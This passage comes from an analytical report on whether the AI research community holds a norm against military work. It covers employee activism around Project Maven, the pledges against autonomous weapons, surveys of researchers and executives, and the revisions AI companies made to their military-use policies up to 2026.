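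If adoption is inevitable, refusing to do the work changes who does it, and perhaps how well, but does not prevent it. Google's point about open-source software supports this, at least for Maven. But the argument works only if researchers who take part can influence what the military does with their work, and a supplier who cannot refuse particular uses has little influence. The argument also gives little guidance on which work to accept. The title implies limits by including the word "some", and most of the petitioners' opponents in 2018 would have accepted a limit on autonomous weapons. They disagreed less with the campaigners than with the Google petitioners, who objected even to analysing drone footage.

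### Why the employees had leverage

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studied the AI activism of 2013 to 2019, drawing partly on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. One of his two explanations for its successes is that AI researchers form an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs and policy aims and whom decision-makers recognise as authorities. Such groups have most influence while an issue is new, uncertain and still handled mainly by technical experts, as autonomous weapons were in 2015.

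The other explanation is bargaining power. AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace, and companies paid between $300,000 and $500,000 a year to people with little or no industry experience. Google also sells to the public, so it has to worry about its reputation in a way that a defence contractor such as Palantir does not. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly.

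In an appendix, Belfield describes employees, managers and the government as three parties who must all agree before the status quo can change. Managers and officials seem to have thought that only the two of them were involved. This account fits what happened over Maven. Belfield also writes that "many, perhaps most" employees opposed collaboration on military AI, but he cites no survey, and his bargaining model doesn't depend on the claim. If a company can't replace a few hundred specialists, their threat to leave can stop a contract whatever the other 80,000 employees think. Google's retreat is therefore good evidence that employees had leverage, but weaker evidence of a widely held norm.

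Belfield left open whether the leverage would last. The supply of trained people might catch up with demand, and a larger field might be less cohesive, since its newcomers had not all attended the same small conferences. The results in his cases were also mixed. In 2018 employees at several companies protested against contracts with American immigration agencies, and those disputes were still unresolved when he wrote.

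### What a list of signatures can measure

About 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees, just under 5%, signed the petition against Project Maven. Unusually, the number of people who could have signed is known, but it is hard to tell what the other 95% thought. Some had never heard of Maven, some supported it, and some agreed with the petition but didn't want to sign under their own names.

Estimates of the number of AI researchers vary widely, so it is uncertain what share of them signed the researchers' letters. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 letter. He cites estimates of the world's AI talent that range from 22,400 to 300,000 people, which makes the signers equivalent to between 1.5% and 20% of the field. A share of 20% would be impressive for an open letter, but at 1.5% the remaining researchers could hold almost any mix of views.

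The headline totals for the 2018 pledge are a poor measure of what the AI profession thought. The organisations listed include an order of nuns, a student Amnesty group and two transhumanist associations. Two companies appear twice, and one entry reads only "founder". None of this discredits the researchers who signed.

If the thin-norm reading is right, the same small circle should have signed each time, and there is some support for this. At least 32 of the 56 people who signed the KAIST boycott also signed the pledge, including Benjamin Kuipers, who had refused military money since long before the campaign existed. But about 2,400 people signed the pledge at its launch, among them dozens of Google and DeepMind staff, so the signers included a committed core and a much larger group around it. It is unknown how committed the larger group was, because nobody asked its members to give anything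 up.

Pledges are more useful for showing what people were prepared to ask for. From 2013 to 2018 the campaign's founders, the 2015 signers, the company founders, the KAIST boycotters and the pledge's signers all addressed only autonomous weapons. On the collapse reading, there should be broad early pledges that people later abandoned. Among these texts, only the Google letter was broad, and it made a demand of an employer without committing its signers to anything.

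### What the signers had done by 2026

The Future of Life Institute's page does not record which signers changed their minds or broke their promise, so the only way to test the pledge is to look at what they did next. For the leaders of large companies, the main source is Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a Fortune article about the Pentagon agreements.

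| Signer in 2018 | Signed as | Company's position by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Organisation | Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" |
| Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Co-founders of DeepMind | As above |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's research and machine intelligence | As above |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind | He had moved to run AI at Microsoft, which had accepted similar terms |
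| Elon Musk | Founder of SpaceX, co-founder of Tesla and OpenAI | His AI company, xAI, had accepted any lawful use |

It is unclear whether the signatories broke the pledge. Supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as building an autonomous weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. Google's agreement also includes a statement that its technology "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but legal experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto uses of its technology.

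The pledge also covers "support" for the use of autonomous weapons, and here the signers' position is much weaker, because their companies have accepted terms that let the customer decide whether the pledge is kept. Individual responsibility is harder to assign, because Hassabis and Legg signed for themselves and the pledge does not say what a signer should do when an employer makes such a deal. A signer who stayed at the company and argued against the contract could claim to have kept their word.

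A researcher would have to trace the smaller organisations' later contracts one company at a time. Some renewed their commitment in public. In October 2022 Clearpath joined Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and Unitree in an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. The six companies promised not to put weapons on their mobile robots or help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

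The robot makers' promise is broader than the 2018 pledge in one respect, because it also rules out guns that a person fires by remote control. It still allows them to sell an army an unarmed robot for reconnaissance. The promise was weak in the way that Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a critical actor would lead one to expect, because Ghost Robotics, an American rival whose robot dog had appeared at a trade show with a rifle on its back a year earlier, did not sign.

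### Could conferences provide a yearly series?

Pledges come at irregular intervals and with different wording, so they cannot be plotted as a trend. But AI conferences are held every year, and organisers publish much of what happens at them. The conferences also matter to the norm, since Belfield counts them among the sources of the field's cohesion.

Their ethics codes are the least useful part. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted a code in 2023 that rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. But small committees write these codes and rarely change them, and few authors would submit a paper that stated that goal. The number of papers rejected under the rule each year would be a better measure, if organisers published it.

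Workshops are easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. At an AI for Peace workshop in 2026, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argued that AI researchers are implicated in weapons development and advised colleagues to refuse military funding when they can. The workshop gave critics a platform, but that doesn't show that the field is listening. At a 2019 meeting on measurement, summarised by Mishra and colleagues, two speakers complained that ethics was missing from the main conference proceedings and confined to small workshops. A rise in the number of workshops could therefore reflect growing concern, or just more ethics work being kept out of the main proceedings.

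Authorship is a more promising measure. Researchers at Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled drones, have co-written papers at major AI conferences, and its chief scientist used to co-manage Facebook's AI research laboratory. One could calculate, for each year, the share of accepted papers with at least one author from a weapons company, which would provide the denominator that pledges lack. The analysis would have to account for new firms such as Helsing entering the market, since they would produce part of any rise. The measure would also exclude academics with Pentagon grants, who have published at these conferences for decades.

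Lists of sponsors have a similar appeal, because a defence company chooses to pay and the organisers agree to take its money. Anyone compiling the series would first need to define a defence sponsor. Counting only companies that earn most of their revenue from armed forces would exclude Google and Microsoft, despite their Pentagon agreements. Counting any company with a military contract would include them, but the total would then have been high long before defence start-ups began to recruit at conferences. A stable definition would let researchers date when weapons companies became ordinary exhibitors. The lists would still omit sponsors that organisers turned away in private, and those refusals would be evidence of a norm against defence sponsorship.

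## Surveys of researchers and engineers since 2019

Signatures and sponsor lists show who took part, but not what everyone else thought. Since 2019, several research teams have surveyed AI researchers, engineers and executives about military work, each choosing different people and asking different questions. The latest of the large surveys closed in July 2024, seven months before Google dropped its weapons pledge. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what experts thought early in the change, but they provide little evidence of whether opinion moved with company policy.

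### Machine learning researchers on their colleagues' work, 2019

In 2019, a year after the protest over Project Maven, academics invited 3,030 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences to answer questions about the ethics and governance of AI. Of these, 524 took part, a response rate of 17%. Some questions concerned military uses of AI, and about 349 people answered each of them. The share who strongly opposed other researchers working on an application depended heavily on what it was:

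- lethal autonomous weapons: 58%
- surveillance tools for the military: 20%
- military logistics: 6%

These questions come close to measuring a norm because they are about what colleagues should do. Moshkina and Arkin did not ask about that in 2007.

The gap between 58% and 6% counts against the collapse reading. If machine learning researchers had shared a general norm against military work, it should have been visible in 2019, when the argument over Maven was still fresh. But few respondents strongly opposed work on logistics, and only a fifth strongly opposed work on surveillance, the closest of the three to what Maven did. These figures leave out respondents who were only somewhat opposed, so they don't show that 94% were content for colleagues to work on military logistics.

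A majority of respondents to the 2019 survey strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons. Because the survey measured opinion at only one point in time, it cannot show whether that norm has since collapsed.

Respondents were also asked what they would do if their own organisation took on work they objected to, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. This figure records intentions and shouldn't be read as a forecast of how many staff a company would lose, since people often do less than they say they will. At Google, about a dozen employees were resigning by the time nearly 4,000 had signed the petition against Maven, or roughly one in 300 signers. That ratio somewhat understates the petitioners' willingness to leave, because Google announced its retreat soon afterwards and some who would have left no longer had a reason to.

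### Engineers on their own work, 2020

The next survey concerned what people in industry would do themselves. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) ran it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The title of their paper, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, comes from two answers, one giving a reason to work on a Pentagon project and the other a reason not to. They used LinkedIn to identify people with AI skills at AI companies in six American cities, emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%.

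The main question was how people felt about working on an AI project that the Department of Defense paid for. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative. Aiken and colleagues wrote that their findings cast doubt on the idea of widespread unwillingness to work with the Pentagon.

But "neutral" could mean "I don't mind" or "it depends on the project", and an experiment in the same survey favours "it depends on the project". Each participant read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for. Two were humanitarian contracts that used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, two were battlefield contracts that used augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, and one was for back-office work. Of those who read about the American humanitarian project, 86% were willing to work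 on it, compared with 42% for the American battlefield project.

These percentages come from very small groups. Only 19 people read the American battlefield version, so 42% is eight people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 64%. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because average willingness was significantly higher for the humanitarian contracts than for the battlefield ones. Willingness did not differ significantly between projects that served only the United States and projects that also served its allies.

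Most of the 19 did not say they were willing, even though the battlefield contract did not involve firing weapons or choosing targets. But the most common response to a battlefield contract was to avoid personally working on the project, a much milder step than resigning. Across all the contracts, 36% of participants would have expressed interest in joining the project, 24% would have done nothing and 20% would have avoided it.

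The reasons people gave are better evidence about norms than the headline figure. In their own words, 59% named concern about doing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon work. When they chose from a list of drawbacks, the most common choice was discomfort with how the department might use the work, and relatively few chose negative reactions from their peers. People who live under a norm expect colleagues to disapprove if they break it, but two years after Maven most of these engineers did not seem very troubled by that prospect. Many had moral concerns about military work, but these seem to have been personal convictions rather than a norm their peers enforced.

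That is evidence for the thin-norm reading, but only 76 people answered the question about drawbacks. Also, just over half of those surveyed had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, where one would expect the least disapproval.

Among survey respondents who felt negative about Pentagon projects, 45% said that they would be more willing to work on one if the application was administrative or otherwise away from combat. Only 9% said the same of a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 40% of those who already felt positive. This suggests that arguments about rivalry with China would have appealed mainly to people who already felt positive. Of all respondents, 67% had never heard of the department's AI ethics principles, adopted in February 2020, and over half said that the principles made no difference to their willingness.

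Aiken and colleagues tested whether the survey's subject explained its low response rate. In a pilot, they removed references to defence and national security from some of the invitations, and the response rate hardly changed. People who declined gave no dominant reason. This suggests that AI professionals ignore surveys in general, not this subject in particular, though the test compared small numbers and could have missed a modest effect. The respondents matched the wider group of AI professionals on employer size, location and type of work, but it is unknown whether they matched it in their opinions of the Pentagon. CSET presented the results as only a first step.

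### Executives of AI firms, about 2020

For a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne surveyed a different group, the people who decide whether a company bids. The thesis went online in October 2025, but the survey is much older. The university's ethics approval dates from 2020, and Bowne had already published an article drawing on the follow-up interviews in February 2021. The answers therefore predate both Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT.

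Bowne, an American military lawyer, wanted to know how the Pentagon could become a better customer. He searched business databases for American firms whose AI products the armed forces could use, and left out those that worked only in fields such as advertising or finance. Of the 370 firms he invited, 111 (30%) completed the survey. Most respondents were senior executives, and all confirmed that they knew how their firm made business decisions.

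This survey has the highest response rate of the group, but its list of firms is the most selective. About 77% of the firms had already carried out a Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from the Pentagon. A company that refused defence work on principle was less likely to describe its products in terms that would get it onto the list, and less likely to answer 73 questions about the Pentagon as a customer. Bowne says that he could not draw a random sample and that the results describe only the firms that replied.

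Two of his findings are easy to confuse because each is about 65%. The executives rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Agree at least somewhat | Disagree at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our company trusts the Department of Defense to use artificial intelligence ethically" | 65% | 76% | 8% |
| The company is comfortable that the department may use its product or service for lethal purposes | 54% | 65% | 11% |

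Bowne reports that 65% of respondents trust the Pentagon and 65% are comfortable with lethal use, but the first figure counts only the two stronger answers, while the second also includes people who somewhat agreed. Counted the same way, comfort with lethal use is 11 points lower than trust. Even so, hardly any of these firms objected.

The statement about lethal purposes in Bowne's survey does not specify whether a person would control the weapon, so firms could have been thinking of either case. The 2019 results suggest that this distinction matters a great deal. Bowne cites a RAND survey by Ryseff and colleagues that did make it. Technologists from Silicon Valley, defence contractors and leading computer science schools were significantly more comfortable with military AI under soldiers' supervision than with fully autonomous systems.

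Bowne recognises that the word "ethically" has a similar problem. No firm disagreed that ethics was important to it, which shows how little the word commits anyone to. He concluded that ethical worries deterred firms less than the cost and difficulty of Pentagon contracts. Three-quarters of the firms thought competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one. On the thin-norm reading, a company that stays away from defence may be avoiding the paperwork, and a simpler contract could bring it in without anyone's principles changing.

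### Researchers worldwide, 2024

The largest survey is the least informative about military AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted on a preprint server since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents worked in 92 countries. A quarter were in the United States, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

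The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 people whose answers were analyzed were 4.3% of those invited. The gap between this survey's response rate and the CSET survey's 4% is therefore smaller than the 7.6% figure suggests.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers how government funding for AI should change in various areas, and report clear preferences for healthcare and education and "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI". This is some evidence that researchers had not come to see defence as a priority by mid-2024, even after two years of war in Ukraine. But it is weak evidence about a norm, because someone can think that colleagues are free to do military work and still want the next grant to go to hospitals. Someone who wants the state to spend less on military AI may also just think that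 it spends enough.

The survey also included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the replies into about fifty categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, including one reply that names armed forces alongside profit-hungry corporations. No category is specifically for weapons or war, and the nearest, geopolitics, has 0.2%. Some worries about weapons must be in the broader categories, so the true share is higher than 0.2%, but if many people had put weapons first, the team would have needed a category for them. The team's longer account from the previous year, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), highlights thirteen findings, and none is about military AI.

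An open-ended question like this measures what people are thinking about, and they may not be thinking about a norm they all take for granted. The 2024 answers could therefore mean either that people in the field barely thought about military AI or that they considered the matter settled.

### Why these results do not form a trend

The table shows why these surveys should not be read as a trend. In date order, they would suggest that opposition fell sharply and then partly returned, with a majority strongly opposed in 2019, three-quarters positive or neutral in 2020, and a lukewarm response in 2024.

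| Survey | Who answered | Replies | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, 2019 | Authors at leading conferences | 524 (17%) | Whether other researchers should do the work | 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | AI staff at American companies | 160 (4%) | Whether they would like to do it themselves | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral |
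| Bowne, about 2020 | Executives at American firms with relevant products | 111 (30%) | Whether their firm is comfortable with a customer | 65% at least somewhat comfortable with lethal use |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers worldwide | 4,260 (4.3%) | What governments should fund | Much weaker enthusiasm for military AI than for health and education |

The surveys sample populations that barely overlap, such as professors, engineers and start-up executives. If these groups hold different opinions, a chart that moves from one survey to the next will show a swing even if each group's opinions stayed the same for a decade.

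The questions also cover different uses of AI. The most quoted 2019 figure is about weapons that attack on their own, while the main CSET question is about an unspecified Pentagon-funded project. If the CSET question had been about autonomous weapons, or if the only published 2019 result had been the one on logistics, the apparent decline in opposition would disappear or even reverse.

A less obvious difference is between attitude and intended action. Someone may disapprove of colleagues' weapons work but take a Pentagon grant for weather models, or refuse all military work without objecting to others doing it. Kuipers, for example, left his research field to avoid the Pentagon but did not hold it against colleagues who stayed. He might well count as tolerant on the 2019 question and as an objector on the 2020 question.

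Earlier research was mixed. Aiken and colleagues mention a survey in which a majority of American technology workers agreed that technology companies should work with the government on military projects, but also a small 2016 study that found a strained, adversarial relationship between the two sides. The safest conclusion from the whole set is that, wherever researchers distinguished between uses, support was high for relief work or logistics, lower for the battlefield, and lowest for weapons that act without a person in control. This pattern was in place by 2019 and also appeared among the 2007 roboticists, so it predates the policy changes that the narrowing reading is meant to explain.

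### How big a change could the 2019 survey detect?

Suppose that someone repeated the 2019 survey today with the same questions and the same number of answers. The two results would differ a little by chance even if opinion had not moved. With 349 answers and a share of 58%, one survey has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. For the difference between two such surveys, the margin is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 349) ≈ 0.073,

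or about 7 points. A second figure of 53% would therefore prove nothing, and one of 50% would be just enough to call a fall.

A difference starts to look real at this threshold, but a survey that size would still miss many real changes. If strong opposition had truly fallen by 7 points, the repeat would have only about an even chance of showing it. The fall would have to be about 10.5 points for an 80% chance. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall would require about 1,500 answers to each question in each wave, more than four times as many as in 2019. The 2019 sample can't be enlarged now, so any future comparison with it will be subject to its margin of error.

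A collapse of the norm would show up easily because it should cause a drop of much more than 10 points, but a gradual softening might not show up.

### What the other 83% might have thought

Those calculations treat the 524 respondents as a random sample of the 3,030 people invited, even though each of them chose to reply. One way to see how this could affect the result is to assume nothing about the people who didn't reply.

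For every 100 authors invited, about 17 replied, and 10 of those (58%) strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons. The share of all invited authors who were strongly opposed could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 83 nonrespondents were, to 93%, if all of them were. The gap between these worst-case bounds equals the share of people who did not answer. For the CSET survey, which had a 4% response rate, the same method puts the share who felt positive about Pentagon projects between 2% and 98%.

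The extremes are implausible, but the bounds show how much the estimate depends on assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents. For a majority of all 3,030 authors to have been strongly opposed, at least 48% of the non-respondents must have been. If non-respondents were strongly opposed only half as often as respondents, at 29%, the overall figure would be 34%. People who care about ethics may be more likely to answer a survey on the subject, so the 58% found among respondents is probably somewhat too high.

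Non-response is a bigger problem when measuring change, because who replies can change too. Suppose exactly half of the authors strongly oppose weapons work and never change their minds. In 2019, 20% of the opponents and 14.5% of the others reply. Opponents then make up 58% of the replies, and the overall response rate is 17%, the same as the actual rate. If the two rates were reversed in 2026, perhaps because objectors had grown tired of the argument or left the field and people with defence contracts wanted their side heard, opponents would make up 42% of the replies. The survey would report a fall of 16 points, more than twice the margin of error, though no one had changed their mind. The response rate would be 17% both times, and nothing in the published results would reveal the problem.

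### The public as a comparison

Polls of the public are more recent and avoid some of these difficulties, but they don't measure the views of researchers and engineers. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in the nine-country survey of January 2026. Hawkish people were more willing than others to accept military AI and, less predictably, so were people who saw greater risks in AI.

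The public in 2026 therefore accepted and rejected about the same military uses of AI as published machine learning researchers had in 2019. This agreement makes an expert norm against autonomous weapons seem less peculiar to the profession, but it does not show that experts' views stayed the same between 2019 and 2026.

Changes in public opinion would also be a poor guide to changes in expert opinion, because the two groups hold different views of AI and the military. In 2024, 87% of the researchers in the UCL survey thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 poll. The CSET respondents had less trust than Americans at large in the military's ability to develop AI, but more trust in the government generally.

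### A repeat survey that would show whether opinion moved

The 2019 survey is the one worth repeating because its questions are about colleagues' conduct and distinguish three uses. A new wave should begin with those questions, using the same wording and answer scale. Any new questions should come afterwards, because asking them earlier could affect the answers to the original ones.

A repeat of the 2019 survey should invite two samples. The first would be a fresh sample of authors at the same conferences, chosen by the same rule as in 2019, to show what the field thinks now. The second would be the people invited in 2019, as far as the original team's records and promises allow. If the fresh sample is more permissive than the 2019 one but the original respondents' views haven't changed, the field has shifted because different people now work in it. Without the second sample, this would look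 the same as researchers changing their minds.

A separate sample of staff at the companies with Pentagon agreements would be worth adding, because conference authors are not the people who train the largest models. Surveying these staff will be harder than it was in 2019. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy may make researchers' views harder to hear. The survey would need an outside organiser and answers that no employer could trace. It would start a new series, since there are no earlier figures to compare its results with.

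To detect a change of 5 points, the organisers need about 1,500 answers to each question. If every respondent answers all three questions, they would need to send roughly 8,800 invitations at the 2019 response rate, or about 35,000 if only 4.3% of those invited give usable answers, as in the UCL survey. The UCL team found 165,226 authors' names in just over four years of papers, so there are enough people to invite.

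The 2019 questions do not cover the terms that companies have since accepted. New questions should cover a few of the uses named in the public survey, as well as supplying a general-purpose model for any lawful use, and should state clearly whether a person approves each attack. For each use, respondents should say whether researchers ought to work on it, whether they would do so themselves, and what share of their colleagues they think would disapprove. The last question is missing from all of the surveys above, and a shared expectation can't be measured without it. The answers might show, for example, that few people object but most believe that their colleagues do. In that case, a company could have held back for years out of respect for a norm that few people supported, and changed course as soon as it found out.

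**Handling non-response.** Sending more emails would raise the number of answers without making them more representative. The organisers would do better to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random and follow up intensively with a payment, a phone call and a one-minute version of the survey. If 60% of that group replied, the share of the invited population whose views are unknown would fall from 83% to about 33%, and the worst-case bounds would narrow accordingly. The organisers should also vary how the invitations describe the topic, as the CSET team did, but with enough people in each group to detect a difference.

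The organisers should write down beforehand what each result would mean. A large fall in strong opposition to work on autonomous weapons, from 58% to below about 45%, would support the collapse reading, provided that the original respondents' views had shifted too. If that figure held while strong opposition to surveillance work fell from 20% to under 14%, the result would support the narrowing reading. Logistics is less useful for this comparison because only 6% strongly opposed it at the start, which leaves little room for a fall. If none of the three figures moved, company policies would have changed without a change in the field's opinions, which is what the thin-norm reading predicts for most military work. The majority would also still oppose work on autonomous weapons, in conflict with what several employers have signed.

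## How companies rewrote their usage policies, 2022 to 2025

The last large survey closed in July 2024, while AI companies were still rewriting their rules on military use. Those rules provide evidence for the years the surveys miss. A usage policy binds a company's customers, while principles such as Google's 2018 list bind the company itself, so a company can promise not to build weapons without forbidding its customers to build them.

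### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker recalls that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, completely prohibited military use when she joined the company in 2021. She led its geopolitics team for about three years, and colleagues often asked for her feedback on the military rules.

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists five revisions in 2022 alone, most of them about how developers registered their applications or got them approved. The revision that mattered to armed forces came on 10 January 2024. Until then, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the policy barred "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told customers not to "use our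 service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog entry for that day lists only clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance", and none of the fourteen entries since February 2021 contains the word "military". When The Intercept asked, spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the ban on harming others covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Verdict quoted a spokesperson as saying it was "not clear" whether the old rule on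 military use allowed such projects.

OpenAI's later reason explains the change better than its earlier one, because keeping the three words would have made it hard to work with the Pentagon, whereas the policy could have been shortened without removing them. The new text was stricter in one respect, since it forbade customers to use weapons as well as develop them. OpenAI had replaced a ban on the whole military field with a ban on one kind of work, as we would expect on the narrowing reading.

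Critics doubted that the remaining ban would exclude much. Lucy Suchman, the ICRAC member who had supported the Google petitioners, told The Intercept that the change left room to support military operations as long as the work did not involve weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers flagging the risks of military use, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety.

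The old ban was also less firm than its wording. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and by January 2024 American military personnel appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. In Legro's terms, the ban was specific, but nobody had tested its durability.

### Anthropic writes exceptions for governments

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's early *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred weapons and, in a list of forbidden business uses, "battlefield management applications", but it did not ban all military use. The company then changed the weapons clause three times.

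| In force from | Weapons clause | Exception for governments |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Bars customers from designing, marketing, helping to distribute or "utilize" weapons | None |
| 6 June 2024 | Bars producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | Yes |
| 15 September 2025 | Adds delivery systems, evading controls on buying weapons, and making high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes |
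| 12 November 2026 | Adds software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and arming drones or vehicles | Yes |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) introduced an exception clause that matters more than the list of prohibited uses. It lets the company, in contracts with certain governments, "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The company that wants the sale therefore also decides whether the exception is safe.

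Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published later that month, described how the company was using the clause. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic wrote that all its other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons". But the weapons rule in the June policy no longer listed using weapons, so the company had described the rule as broader than it was. Other clauses, such as the ban on facilitating violence, might still have covered weapons use.

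In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir (a data company with a large defence business) and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on systems cleared for secret data. Anthropic did not need to rewrite its policy, because the June clause already allowed separate terms for governments. Comparing only the published versions would therefore have shown no change that month.

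Anthropic did announce its next revision. *Usage policy update* (2025) described new rules on cyber attacks, looser rules on political content and clearer language on law enforcement, and presented these as some of the changes. It did not mention that the weapons clause had become longer and more detailed, as shown by the text preserved in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors the terms of more than 300 platforms. This omission is a reason not to assume that unannounced changes loosen a policy.

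### Meta exempts customers and Google deletes its list

Meta's licence for its Llama models had among the broadest restrictions, barring use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that American government agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the offer to some allied governments. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the United States would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard.

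Meta announced the exemption openly but kept the ban in the licence for Llama 3.3, which came out a month later. A line-by-line comparison of the licences would therefore not show the exemption. Meta had narrowed its rule by customer, whereas OpenAI had done so by type of work.

The ban had also been hard to enforce because users can download Llama and run it on their own computers. Shortly before Meta's announcement, it emerged that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older version of the model.

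Google went further in February 2025, when it replaced its 2018 principles with a shorter set that dropped the entire list of excluded applications, including weapons. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the post announcing the change with a Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on it. Reporters pointed out the removal of the list, which the post did not dwell on.

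Google removed its weapons rule and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, did not add a narrower one. Judged on the policy text alone, its case fits the collapse reading best.

### Microsoft and Amazon had no ban to delete

In October 2018, months after Google withdrew from Maven, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the US military and would let employees who objected seek other work inside the company. The same month Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Neither company has banned all military use of its AI services, but Amazon's responsible-AI policy for cloud customers limits using them to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

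Both firms also resell other companies' models, so their position affected what other developers' bans could achieve. While OpenAI still banned military use, Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's software. Suchman and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, both raised this with The Intercept. Microsoft and Amazon fit the thin-norm reading because they reached their present position without having to change any text.

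### Revisions up to December 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI added military use back to its usage policies as something that requires permission. *Usage policies* (2025) bars customers from "weapons development, procurement, or use" and from "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In the changelog, the company described the update only as a universal set of policies for all its products.

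The latest version, which OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 and put into force on 20 November, keeps the weapons clause and extends the approval rule to law enforcement. It also adds that OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", but does not list those restrictions. A few months earlier, ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons Development Including CBRNE* (2026) had described the weapons ban as "stated without exception". That was accurate for the clause itself, but an approved military customer might be allowed to do things the clause prohibits.

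The policy refers such customers to a separate document, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In it OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". It does not exclude offensive military operations, because it thinks the line between offence and defence depends on purpose and context. Targeting is also "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it get closer scrutiny.

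OpenAI holds that a person need not approve each action if people decide what kind of target the system may attack, for how long, over what area and under what constraints. This is close to the position of Directive 3000.09, and both depend on what counts as "appropriate". An ordinary customer who reads the weapons clause would conclude that OpenAI forbids its models to help with targeting, while an approved ministry of defence could conclude from the principles that OpenAI allows it.

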